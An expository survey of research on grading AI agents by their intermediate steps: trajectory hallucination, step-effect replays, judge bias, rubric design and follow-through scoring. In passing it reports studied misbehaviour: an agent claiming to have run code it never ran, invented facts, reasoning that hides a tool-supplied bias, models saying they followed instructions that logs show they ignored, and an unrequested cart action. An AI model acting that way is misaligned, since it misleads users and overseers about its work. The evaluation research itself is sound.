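Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for unsupported claims in each agent's whole trajectory, not just its final report. They tested six research agents on 100 questions, which they call DeepHalluBench. They split every plan and summary into individual claims or actions and compared the claims with the documents the agent had retrieved. Between 22% and 32% of each agent's claims either had no support in those documents or cited the wrong one.

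These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered another 25 so that they had no answer. They could also examine only the parts of each trajectory that the provider displays, which for Grok included none of the planning.

The results on the 50 short-answer questions, half of which were unanswerable, are more useful for comparing agents. Qwen's agent scored 36% and OpenAI's scored 28%, but Qwen's agent got none of the answerable questions right. Its whole score came from correctly reporting that 72% of the unanswerable questions had no answer. OpenAI's agent got 28% of each kind right. An agent that always replied "there is no answer" would have scored 50%, higher than any of the six agents tested.

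Adding up scores for the work can hide differences in the same way. The agents from Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity each had a combined rate of about 22% for unsupported and wrongly cited claims. OpenAI's agent made things up more often (14.6% of claims, against 9.8% for Perplexity's), while Perplexity's cited the wrong document more often (12.2%, against 7.5%). Someone checking the citations will find a wrong citation much easier to fix than a made-up claim.

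Zhan and colleagues also traced later errors back to the earlier ones that led to them. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the original errors occurred in the first third of the trajectory. A mistaken early claim may therefore shape much of an agent's later work and its report, with nothing in the text to show that the claim was the source.

### Agents with matching scores

The tables in Sakib and colleagues allow a rough count of how often two agents with similar results differ in their work. Comparing eight models on three kinds of task gives 84 pairs. In 17 of them, the two models' verdict scores were within 3 points of each other. In 6 of those 17, their reasoning scores differed by at least 10 points.

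About a third of the pairs with similar verdict scores had such a gap in reasoning, compared with 14 of the other 67 pairs, or about a fifth, whose verdict scores were further apart. So in this study, similar verdict scores gave no reason to expect similar reasoning. The count is crude, since the pairs overlap and the samples are small enough that some of the gaps could be luck. But it is probably the closest that published results come to an answer.

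A smaller study, *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), found a similar contrast with a different method. Each question has a checklist of the steps a careful agent should take. One question asks how many points the drivers over 28 scored in a Formula 1 race. The agent has to identify the race from something a driver said on the radio during the previous one.

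The agent based on o3-mini never looked up the race calendar. It made up the next race, produced results for the wrong one and claimed to have added up the points with code it never ran. The agent based on GPT-4.1-mini found the right race and its results, but picked out the wrong drivers. Both final answers were wrong, so a grader who saw only those would have given both agents zero, but on the checklist they scored 25 and 97 out of 100, respectively.

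On 15 questions from GAIA, a public test for research assistants, o3-mini got six right and GPT-4.1-mini got five, but their average checklist scores were 44 and 70, respectively. A difference of one correct answer could easily be chance. The gap in checklist scores is harder to attribute to chance because the checklists had 99 items in all.

This kind of checklist rewards one particular way of working. A third agent, based on the full GPT-4.1, answered the Formula 1 question correctly but lost 16 points for adding up the drivers' points itself instead of running code. A bank might insist on code, but the manager choosing a supplier of steel fittings would only want the sum to be right.

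The table below lists some of the closest matches. The last row comes from Huang and colleagues' picture puzzles, which they gave to vision-language models rather than agents.

| Pair and task | Final result | Work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen-3 8B, Reddit moderation (Sakib and colleagues) | 64.0% and 64.0% for verdicts | 26.0% and 10.3% for reasoning |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, shop refunds (Sakib and colleagues) | 54.8% and 54.0% for verdicts | invented facts in 24.0% and 10.7% of runs |
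| o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, GAIA (Gritta and colleagues) | 40.0% and 33.3% of answers right | 44 and 70 on the checklists |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 and VILA1.5, picture analogies (Huang and colleagues) | 47.95% and 47.98% overall | 0.21 and 0.42 for reasoning |

The picture analogies look like the perfect example, because the overall scores are practically identical and one reasoning score is double the other. A typical puzzle pairs a bald eagle with a basketball (a national symbol and a sport from the same country) and asks what goes with a lion. But the reasoning score measures more than the quality of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues break each answer into steps and score step t as

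sₜ = 0.9 × Rₜ × Dₜ + 0.1 × Kₜ

where R is how reasonable the step is, D is how distinct its concepts are, and K is 1 if the step draws on relevant knowledge and 0 if not. The score for the whole answer is

S = Σ sₜ × 0.9ᵗ

A perfect answer with one step therefore scores 0.9, and one with two steps scores 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so longer reasoning scores higher. Many answers to these analogies had no identifiable steps and scored close to zero. VILA1.5 may have reasoned better than InternLM, or it may just have written down some reasoning more often.

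On the study's other task, which asks for a link between two unrelated things, the same two models had identical reasoning scores of 1.14, so a difference in how two models work on one kind of question need not carry over to another. The same table also shows that models with similar reasoning scores can have different overall scores. On the analogies, GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max had almost the same reasoning score (0.64 and 0.63), but GPT-4o's overall score was 9 points higher.

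### Do better steps go with better results?

Final accuracy is only a partial guide to step accuracy, so an evaluator can't judge an agent's steps by grading results alone, even with many tasks. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures across 16 models, using 485 questions that require several tools. The correlation was 0.63, so step accuracy accounted for about 40% of the variation in final accuracy (0.63² ≈ 0.40).

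This may overstate the link. With only 16 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.86. The correlation also depends heavily on the two weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command R+, which did badly on both measures. Without them it falls to about 0.39. The link seems to be weak among reasonably good agents, which are the ones people usually compare.

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B got nearly the same share of final answers right (45.9% and 46.2%), but scored 60.0% and 71.6% on steps. The models in the study date from 2024, so this comparison is mostly of historical interest.

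"Step accuracy" also has an unusual meaning here. Nath and colleagues showed each model pairs of steps, one flawed and one corrected by a person, and recorded how often it preferred the corrected one. They did not grade the steps that the model itself took. Recognising a good step is a different skill from taking one, just as many people can spot a chess blunder without being able to find a better move. A correlation based on the models' own steps could be higher or lower.

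In the web-agent study, Sakib and colleagues ran the same tasks again with hints about where to look. This comes closer than a correlation across models to showing what would happen if one agent improved its work. On the shop refunds, the share of needed pages that agents visited rose by 16 percentage points, and their verdict scores rose by 11.4 points. On the Wikipedia edits, page visits rose by 3.2 points and reasoning scores by 4.6, but verdict scores did not change on average, and five of the eight models got worse. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the hints led agents to evidence that contradicted the first page and that the agents then didn't know what to do with it.

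Better work therefore improved the verdicts in one setting but not on the Wikipedia tasks, where an evaluator who graded only the verdicts would have concluded that the hints did nothing.

The distinction between right answers and sound working is older than LLM agents. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared training language models on maths problems with feedback on only the final answer and with feedback on the steps. Feedback on the answer was enough to produce models that rarely got it wrong, and it needed fewer human labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped produce models that rarely made mistakes in their working. Two models could therefore give similar answers but have quite different working, depending on how they were trained.

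Language models have become far better at mathematics since 2022, so the size of any gap between right answers and sound reasoning that year can't be used to estimate the gap today. But the gap doesn't necessarily close as models improve, because people also give them harder problems. In the 2025 olympiad results mentioned earlier, models reached the right answer about twice as often as they reasoned soundly.

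### Who did the grading

In all the agent studies above, programs or language models produced most of the scores for the work, and people mainly prepared the material or checked a sample.

| Study | Who or what scored the work | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | labelled which projects had each flaw |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | checked 150 judgements and 131 disqualified successes |
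| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | checked the airline tasks for faults |
| Sakib and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 for reasoning, programs for the rest | scored 100 samples of reasoning |
| Zhan and colleagues | a series of language models | labelled 20 trajectories, about 8,800 items |
| Gritta and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | answered checklist questions to test the judge |

In ToolComp, people corrected the steps, but the scores came from comparing models' preferences with those corrections. For the picture puzzles, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did the scoring, and eight experts rated 200 pieces of reasoning as a check.

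None of these studies based its comparison on blinded human grades of the agents' intermediate answers. The human checks were no substitute, because they were meant to test whether the automatic grader could be trusted. Cao and colleagues reviewed the disqualified runs themselves and broke down the errors by model, so they may well have known which model's run they were reading. Zhan and colleagues had two people independently label the same 20 trajectories, which is good practice, but then used the agreed labels to improve their automatic grader, so the labels could not also serve as a fresh test of it.

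A second gap is that most of these researchers compared the work with a score for the result, not with what the agent wrote at the end. Luo and colleagues were the exception, as their auditor read the finished papers. A score is much coarser than a summary, so the customer-service agent that invents a flight time gets full marks if the database is right, while a grader who knows the timetable could spot the mistake in its closing message. A careful reader of the final text might therefore see some of the differences that these studies call hidden.

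## What does a score for an intermediate answer measure?

A grader who gives one of B's intermediate answers 2 points out of 5 may mean that the answer is wrong, that B had poor grounds for it, or that it made B's recommendation worse. An answer can do well in one of these respects and badly in another, so a rubric has to specify which one graders should score.

### Correctness, justification and effect

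An answer's correctness is whether it is true. Its justification is whether it was a good answer given what the agent knew at that point. Its effect is whether the final result would have been different if the agent had answered differently. In the supplier example, these can come apart as follows:

| What B does | Correct | Justified | Changes the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the current price from an expired list that happens to match the invoices | yes | no | no |
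| Copies a misprinted price from the only invoice on file | no | yes | possibly |
| Misreads the delivery records when every cost favours switching | no | no | no |
| Finds an exit fee in the contract that wipes out the savings | yes | yes | yes |

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives a typical case of a correct answer without justification. An agent reports that nobody wrote a review of an incident. It may be right, but it searched only the ticket system, and the company keeps such reviews elsewhere.

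"Given what the agent knew" is therefore an unreliable standard, because an agent that has read almost nothing has little evidence that its answer could contradict. A rubric needs to cover both whether the answer follows from the evidence the agent had and whether the agent should have looked further before answering.

Wrong answers differ in justification too. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played poker. Before each move, they stated their estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance needed to justify staying in, the rule they were applying and their decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from a simple reference strategy in 38% of its decisions. Wang could analyse 653 of these departures. In 38% of those 653, the model had badly misjudged its chance of winning. In another 33%, its estimates were reasonable and its rule was right, but its decision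 didn't follow from them, and the rest were close calls.

In one poker hand, the model estimated its chance of winning at 42%, noted that it needed only 16.7%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then called instead. A correctness score gives zero both to this move and to one based on a bad estimate, although a developer would fix the two problems differently.

### The effect of replacing one step

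He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of a step as

θₜ(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | τ₁:ₜ₋₁]

Here a is what the agent did at step t, a′ is an alternative, and Y is the final result, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The history τ₁:ₜ₋₁ is everything that happened before step t, and it stays fixed. E is the average over all the ways the run might continue. The formula gives the expected change in the final result if the agent had done something else at this one step.

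Suppose B has just stated, wrongly, that the new supplier is often late. The manager could restore B's run to that moment and let it continue a hundred times from "often late" and a hundred times from "usually on time". If B's recommendation is right 90 times after "often late" and 94 times after "usually on time", correcting the answer has an effect of 0.04. The effect depends on the replacement answer, so "the records are incomplete" might give a different figure.

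*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's chance of reaching a given answer just before and just after each step of its reasoning. By this kind of measure, even an essential step can have no effect. For example, a strong model evaluating a logical expression has to work out every part of it, but if it would get each part right on every retry, no single part changes its chance of reaching the answer.

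Models also often regenerate a removed idea later, according to *Thought Branches* (2025). *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the vast majority of changes to a single step made no meaningful difference, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Replacing one step can therefore understate how much a model relied on the idea in it. A replacement that means the same as the original is also uninformative, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a measure based on replacements that differ in meaning.

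### An attempt to measure step effects

He and colleagues tried to measure these effects in a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Its task was file localisation: reading a bug report and naming the files that need changing. They used 499 episodes from 12 software projects. The correct files were the ones the developers' fix had changed, so the researchers could check every result automatically.

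They took 38 of the tasks and chose five evenly spaced points in each run, 190 in total. At each point, they restored the history and let the agent continue eight times. Where the agent always took the same next action, they substituted a different one, actually ran it, and let the agent continue from the output. They replayed 1,901 continuations over 12.7 hours. They measured the result as the share of the correct files that the agent named.

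About 10 of the 190 effects were significant at the 5% level, as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correction for multiple testing. More than half of the estimates were exactly zero.

With only eight replays, this is weak evidence that the steps had no effect. If each result is either right or wrong and the agent succeeds half the time from a given point, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Only a change of about 50 points would be statistically significant, even before any correction. Detecting a 10-point change with 80% power would take nearly 400 runs on each side.

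The tasks were also easy for this agent, which found all the correct files in 94% of the 499 episodes. When an agent is going to succeed anyway, most single steps can't matter much. He and colleagues found that the amount of variation between replays depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on how far into the run the replay began. They limit their conclusion to what anyone can feasibly measure, which seems right.

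Du and colleagues used 50 replays per step on maths problems, with much smaller models, and did find influential steps. In one set of problems, 1.8% of the steps of a 1.7-billion-parameter model changed its chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. An evaluator may therefore have to replay many ordinary steps to find an influential one.

### Asking a judge which step was to blame

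A less demanding method is to have a language model read the run and pick the responsible step. He and colleagues tested this on 70 episodes, using the same model and rubric to judge each episode twice. The model was given only the first 60% of the run, without the outcome, in one condition and the whole run with the outcome in the other. With the whole run and the outcome, it picked a later step in 59 episodes, the same step in 10 and an earlier step in one. The average position of the chosen step moved from 21% of the way through the run to 75%.

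He et al. regard this as a bias. Later events are partly consequences of the step being judged, so using them distorts an estimate of what that step contributed. Two other language models showed similar shifts on 23 of the episodes, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one judge.

The size of the shift is hard to interpret, though. A judge that sees only the first 60% of a run cannot blame any later step. If judges chose steps at random, the average choice would fall at 30% for this judge and 50% for one that saw the whole run, so the cut-off alone would produce a shift of 20 points. The actual shift was 54 points, which is too large for random choice to explain. But a judge that rightly blamed late steps when it saw the whole run would also show a large shift, and nobody knows which steps were responsible. It is also unclear what "blame" meant in the 51 episodes that had not failed.

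### What this means for human graders

The study included no human graders, and people in a blinded comparison would normally score how good a step is, not how it affected the result. He and colleagues accept that the two differ. Annotators may all agree that a step is defective when it had no effect on the result, or see nothing remarkable in a step that was decisive. In their example, a text search that finds nothing adds no content for the agent to use later, but it may lead the agent to abandon the right folder.

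Quality scores are useful here as evidence of what an agent tends to do, which takes more than one task to establish. The failure to find step effects is therefore not a reason to distrust the scores.

The study is, however, a reason not to use rubrics that award points for how much an answer "contributed to the result". Graders would have to estimate that contribution by reading, when 1,901 replays were not enough to determine it. The study is also a reason not to say that A's recommendations are better because of its delivery answers when graders have only scored those answers higher. Whether graders should see an agent's later steps is a separate choice about blinding.

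Du and colleagues provide further evidence that a step's importance is hard to judge from its text. In one maths solution, the model rechecks its work in two sentences that read almost alike. One had no effect, while the other raised the model's chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models did badly at picking out the influential steps. Even after special training, they achieved only 10–20% of the attainable score on solutions with correct final answers, compared with about half on solutions with wrong ones. People might do better, but the low scores on correct solutions are discouraging for comparisons of agents whose final outputs are mostly right.

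### Matching the answers of two agents

The manager fixed the five sub-questions so that A's and B's answers would correspond. Otherwise, A might ask about prices, exit fees and delivery, while B might start with the quality of the steel. Comparing each run with a single reference solution is unfair to an agent that took another route. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes most existing evaluators for relying on a single reference path when many tasks have several valid ones.

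This unfairness can be large. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) compared two scoring methods on runs that were all correct and efficient and differed only in the order of their tool calls. For Claude Sonnet 4, scores from an existing method, PIPA, had a standard deviation of 10 points. A method based on a bank of the evidence gathered reduced this to 1.3 points.

Fixing the questions in advance avoids this problem, but it also does some of the agents' planning for them. B might never have considered exit fees if they weren't on the list. With fixed questions, the comparison therefore doesn't measure planning, and an agent that plans badly may score too high.

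Alternatively, the agents can choose their own questions, and someone can map their answers to a common list afterwards. *M^3-Bench* (2025) does this automatically for tool calls. It scores how similar each of the agent's calls is to each reference call, then finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity and discards pairs that are too dissimilar.

The same procedure could work for answers. Suppose the list contains "current price" and "cost of changing". B gives one answer about what the firm pays now and what leaving would cost, and another about the price on the invoices. The similarities might be:

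| B's answer | Current price | Cost of changing |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm pays now and what leaving would cost | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The price on the invoices | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Taking the most similar pair first would match the combined answer to the current price and leave the invoice answer with the cost of changing, for a total of 0.9. The best overall matching pairs the invoice answer with the current price and the combined answer with the cost of changing, for a total of 1.4. This is more sensible, but it ignores half of the combined answer because each answer can be matched only once.

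Mapping also discards anything that isn't on the list. If B discovers that the new supplier is close to bankruptcy, that may be the most valuable finding in either run, but it adds nothing to B's score unless it matches an item on the list.

Differences in log format make mapping harder. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) has a language model convert each coding agent's log into a standard summary of the goal, the context explored, the edits made and the overall path. The model must describe only visible actions and edits, without guessing at correctness or unstated reasoning. This makes the logs easier to compare, but graders then depend on another summary that, like an agent's own, can hide differences.

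A third approach is to grade agents on whatever questions they chose to answer and score coverage separately. *AgentLens* (2026) does something similar with coding agents. It maps each run to a shared set of solution states, measures what fraction of them the agent reached, and separately measures whether it reached them in a sensible order. It then combines its measures using weights chosen to predict whether a run passes its tests. These weights favour measures that predict the outcome, so an evaluator looking for differences that the outcome hides would do better to report the measures separately.

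Scoring coverage separately still measures planning, but the quality scores are no longer directly comparable, because each agent is graded only on the questions it answered. Suppose A answers all five of the manager's questions and gets four right, while B answers only the three easiest and gets all three right. B's accuracy is 100% and A's is 80%, although A has given the manager more correct answers. Comparing the agents only on the three questions they both answered would be fairer, but it would leave out the two hardest.

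| Approach | What the comparison stops measuring |
|---|---|
| Fix the questions in advance | whether an agent would have asked the right questions |
| Map answers to a common list | findings outside the list, and how well the agent divided up the problem |
| Score coverage separately | how the agents' answers compare on one full set of questions |

For the supplier decision, fixed questions are probably best, because the manager wants to know which agent's figures to trust. If planning matters too, the manager can give both agents only the main question in a separate set of runs and score those runs for coverage.

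### Does the written answer show how the agent got there?

Agents often explain their intermediate answers, for example by saying "I averaged the last three invoices". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the agent to its answer. Faithfulness doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, but it matters when scoring justification if graders give credit for the explanation.

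Models often leave influences out of their stated reasoning, and they may do so more when the influence comes from a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models opinion questions along with a clue to the user's leanings, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer matched the clue, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer.

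All 15 models mentioned this less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. This is worrying because agents get most of their information from tools. If B reads an email in which the manager complains about the current supplier, it may lean towards switching and explain its advice entirely in terms of price.

Coincidental matches may explain part of the gap. Only 43–58% of answers matched the clue, and because each question had two opposing sides, many of those answers could have matched by chance. If models paid less attention to clues from tools, more of the matches with those clues would be coincidences, and there would be no influence to report in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used only questions on which the model took no firm position without a clue, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

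An agent's description of its procedure can also be false. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) asked six models to read 50 files one at a time. In the 60 sessions with no added emphasis, the models agreed at least 90% of the time, but the tool logs showed that none of them complied. But when the request expressly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied in at least 90% of cases. These rates are a poor guide to current agents because the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

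Shin then asked nine blinded non-experts to judge from the text alone whether a model had followed its instructions. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, and they barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.13). Shin attributes this to the data-processing inequality, but the inequality doesn't rule out detection from text. Language models reading the same material chose the right one of three categories 40–53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. Guessing would also usually have identified some of the 15 compliant sessions, so the raters may have been inclined to assume that the models had not complied.

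Some apparent unfaithfulness comes from how researchers extract a model's conclusion from its reasoning. In the poker study, Wang first used a program that searched the models' prose for phrases such as "should raise". By that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its conclusion 26% of the time. When the model had to state its decision on a labelled line, the figure fell to 0.7%. The program had often picked up options the model mentioned and then rejected. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking each agent to state its answer to every sub-question explicitly.

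### Grading the evidence instead

If explanations are unreliable, an evaluator can ignore them and check what the agent looked at. Flynt's program GroundEval does this using a contract for each question, which lists the sources the agent must check, the sources it may use and any cut-off date. The program drafts the contract by observing a run, and a person corrects it. Because the contract doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions, agents can satisfy it in different ways.

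The program scores the final answer and the trajectory separately, then combines them:

S = (wₐ × answer score + wₜ × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

The weights wₐ and wₜ depend on the type of question, and v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke a rule about access or dates. For questions about whether something is missing, the trajectory counts for 70%, because a correct "no" is worth little if the agent didn't search properly.

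In Flynt's main example, an agent had to say whether anyone had created a certain page on a company's internal site. It said no, in fluent and detailed prose, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. The answer score was 0, the trajectory score was 0.273 and the combined score was 0.191. Two language models judged the same response and gave it 0.90 and 0.85.

But those judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, so they could not have known which pages the agent had opened. The example supports giving graders the record, but not replacing them with a program. All three of Flynt's worked examples also involve wrong answers, so none shows a right answer reached from invalid evidence, which is the problem that motivates the method.

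Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company. On questions about missing items, the model's average answer score was 0.359 with access to the company's documents and 0.487 without them. On questions about cause and effect, it was 0.063 with the documents and 0.220 without them. The model may have used the documents badly, but drops this large could also come from problems with the questions or the scoring.

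Automatic scoring doesn't eliminate judgement either, because someone has to decide what goes into the contract. One question asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent concluded that she could have, because she had attended a meeting with both of them. The contract's answer was no, because her role gave her no access to meeting transcripts. But people can learn about a discussion without reading a transcript, so a human grader might reasonably have given the agent some credit.

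A record of tool calls also doesn't show whether an agent used what it opened. B could open every invoice and still take the price from memory. A grader who has B's stated price and the invoices B opened can at least check whether the price follows from the invoices. If it does, the manager has good reason to rely on the price, even if B's explanation of how it got the price is incomplete.

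## How should a rubric score answers that depend on one another?

The manager's fifth question, about payback, depends on the answers to the first, second and fourth. An agent might get the current price wrong but correctly calculate the payback period from that price. The rubric should specify in advance whether that payback answer earns credit, because graders who decide case by case will probably score the two agents by different rules.

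### Writing the criteria before the runs

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from building a system that grades web agents. A language model writes a rubric for each task, and the system scores the agent's run against it. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. The model now writes the rubric from the task alone.

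People can make the same mistake. A manager who has already read A's answers may decide that a month-by-month breakdown of prices is essential because A happened to give one.

Some rubrics for training do the opposite. *DRACO* (2026) tells the model to base every criterion on something in the trajectory, ideally a specific mistake. That makes sense when the aim is to correct one agent's faults, but in a comparison it would mean grading A and B on different criteria.

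Rosset and colleagues also found that models invent requirements, which the paper calls phantom criteria. One task was to find a live music event and then songs by its performers. The original rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without the three invented criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

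Their other examples are harder to interpret. The score for a hotel search rose from 2 out of 8 to 9 out of 9, but the two invented criteria accounted for only four of the missing points. Removing them would have left the agent with 2 out of 4, so the rest of the improvement must have come from other changes to the rubric or the scoring. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their system's gains in agreement with human labels to better rubrics, but they call this estimate anecdotal and did not test each rule separately.

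Unrequested actions are a sensible exception to writing every criterion in advance, because nobody can list them all. One agent, asked only to compare delivery options for a car part, also put the part in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues therefore check each run for side effects afterwards. An evaluator comparing two agents can do this fairly by asking whether each one changed anything that the user had not asked it to change.

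### A sample criterion

A rubric for intermediate answers can score correctness, support by evidence and completeness separately. For the first sub-question, where the right answer is $4.50 per fitting including 50 cents for delivery, the criterion might look like this:

| Points | Correctness | Support by evidence | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The stated price is within 5 cents of the invoices | The agent used current invoices and says which | The price covers the fitting and delivery |
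| 1 | It is 6 to 20 cents out | The agent used a real but weaker source, such as one old invoice | The agent gives a price but says that it leaves out delivery |
| 0 | It is further out, or there is no price | There is no source, or the source does not contain the figures | There is no price |

The levels describe things a grader can check, because labels such as "good", "fair" and "poor" would leave each grader to decide how large an error is acceptable.

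The columns are also meant to avoid penalising one fault twice. An agent that answers "$4.00, not including delivery" gives a true but incomplete answer, so it gets 2 for correctness and 1 for completeness. An agent that answers "$4.00 including delivery" gets 0 for correctness but 2 for completeness. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that could penalise one conceptual error twice, by blocking several checkpoints and by deducting for a major error. Solutions with substantial progress could end up with 0 out of 7.

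### Criteria that do not apply

Some criteria matter only under certain conditions. A criterion about converting the new supplier's price into dollars applies only if the offer is in another currency. Rosset and colleagues leave such criteria out of both halves of the fraction when the condition does not hold:

process score = Σ earned pointsᵢ / Σ maximum pointsᵢ

Both sums run over the criteria i that apply. In one of their examples, a user asks what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates. The agent earned 2 out of 2 for running the search, 7 out of 7 for establishing that direct flights existed, and 1 out of 4 for the seat price, for a score of 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flights, the seat-price criterion would have dropped out and the same work on the other two criteria would have earned 9/9.

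A "not applicable" rule is easy to abuse, because excluding a question that an agent skipped rewards the agent for skipping it. Similarly, the smallest model in *AgentProcessBench*, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, which gave it fewer chances to go wrong. A missing answer should therefore score zero. Whether a criterion applies should depend on the files, and the manager can decide that once for both agents.

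Obstacles outside an agent's control need a separate rule. Rosset and colleagues do not deduct process points when a website requires a login the agent was never given, or when a product is out of stock, as long as the agent reports the problem clearly. They deduct points for giving up after one failed attempt. A damaged invoice file would affect A and B equally, but a website might be down only during B's run. Removing the affected question for B alone would give the two agents different tests, so it's better to repeat the run or remove the question for both.

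Giving a blocked agent full credit makes sense only if the evaluator also reports the outcome. Rosset and colleagues score the outcome separately, by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. On one set of web tasks, their system gave GPT-5 a passing process score in 63.5% of runs but marked the outcome a success in only 39.9%. Process and outcome can differ even when nothing blocks the agent. In the AirAsia example, the agent earned 77% of the process points although it did badly on the one thing the user wanted to know.

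### One early mistake

Suppose the manager now needs to order fittings and asks two more agents, C and D, five questions. Next year's demand depends on last year's use, and the number of pallets depends on next year's demand. The other two questions are independent.

| Question | Correct answer | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many fittings did the firm use last year? | 24,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
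| How many will it need if demand grows by 10%? | 26,400 | 22,000 | 26,400 |
| How many pallets is that, at 2,200 per pallet? | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| How long does delivery take? | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| What is the smallest order? | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| **Strict score** | | **0.4** | **0.6** |
| **Follow-through score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

Strict scoring compares each answer with the correct one. C has three wrong answers and D has two, so D wins. Follow-through scoring gives credit for an answer that correctly uses an earlier wrong result. C's 22,000 is 10% more than its earlier wrong answer of 20,000, and 22,000 fittings do fill 10 pallets, so C loses only one point and wins.

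Strict scoring measures how many of the figures the manager can safely use. That matters more if the order has to go out this afternoon, because D's figure of 12 pallets is right and C's figure of 10 is wrong. Follow-through scoring estimates how often an agent does a single step correctly, which matters more when choosing an agent for next year's tasks. C made one mistake and D made two, but C's happened to come at the start of a chain. If C had instead got only the delivery time wrong, its strict score would have been 0.8.

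Teachers face a similar problem when marking mathematics examinations, and they often give method marks for a correct approach even when the final number is wrong. A rubric in *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests language models on Greek school examinations, gives 0.75 for an entirely correct method with a minor arithmetic error and 0.5 for getting halfway. Follow-through credit, which examiners often call "error carried forward", extends the idea from one question to the next. It helps an examiner find out what a pupil can do, but an engineer using the pupil's answer to build a bridge would want strict scoring.

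For each answer, graders can record both whether it is correct and whether it follows from the agent's own earlier answers. The first judgement gives the strict score and the second gives the follow-through score, so graders don't have to choose between the rules while grading. C's pallet count is incorrect but follows from C's earlier answers, while D's delivery time is a new mistake. A spreadsheet can calculate the expected follow-through answers from the agent's earlier ones, so the grader doesn't have to redo the arithmetic.

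The rubric should also specify how to score an agent that makes the same mistake twice. If B leaves delivery out of both the current price and the new one, both errors come from the same misunderstanding, but neither error causes the other. Deducting points for both is simpler, and probably right if the manager needs both prices.

### How strict scoring stretches differences

A summary can make two agents look closer than they are, and strict scoring of dependent answers can do the reverse. Suppose again that A does each piece of work correctly 90% of the time and B 70%. If five answers form a chain in which each needs the one before it, the kth answer is right with probability pᵏ, ignoring lucky cancellations. The expected strict scores are

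A: (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) / 5 = 0.74

B: (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵) / 5 = 0.39

The 20-point gap has become 35 points. Follow-through scoring would keep it at 20.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on chains of six tool calls, where each tool's output became the next tool's input. The model got 57% of its calls right when given a correct history and 18% when working from its own earlier results.

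Under strict scoring, none of the 869 calls that the models made after an error was correct. We can infer little about the models from this, because each tool transformed its input with hidden numbers. After an error, a model could not work out what the correct value would have been, so it would have scored zero even if it had handled every later step perfectly.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same outputs, counting a call as correct if it followed from the value the model actually had. Llama 3.1 8B was about 15% less likely to make a correct call after an error than before one, and ALLaM-2 7B was about 32% less likely. Under strict scoring, both drops had been 100%. The estimates are rough (the 89% interval for ALLaM runs from 7% to 50%), and both models are small. The calls also only required copying a number and applying a simple rule, so errors might reduce accuracy more on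 harder tasks.

Rescoring required no new runs because every output had been kept. The paper lists several drawbacks, though: each call no longer has a single correct answer, comparisons between systems are less exact, and a high score no longer implies that the agent finished the task. It reports both scores and uses the strict one as its main result.

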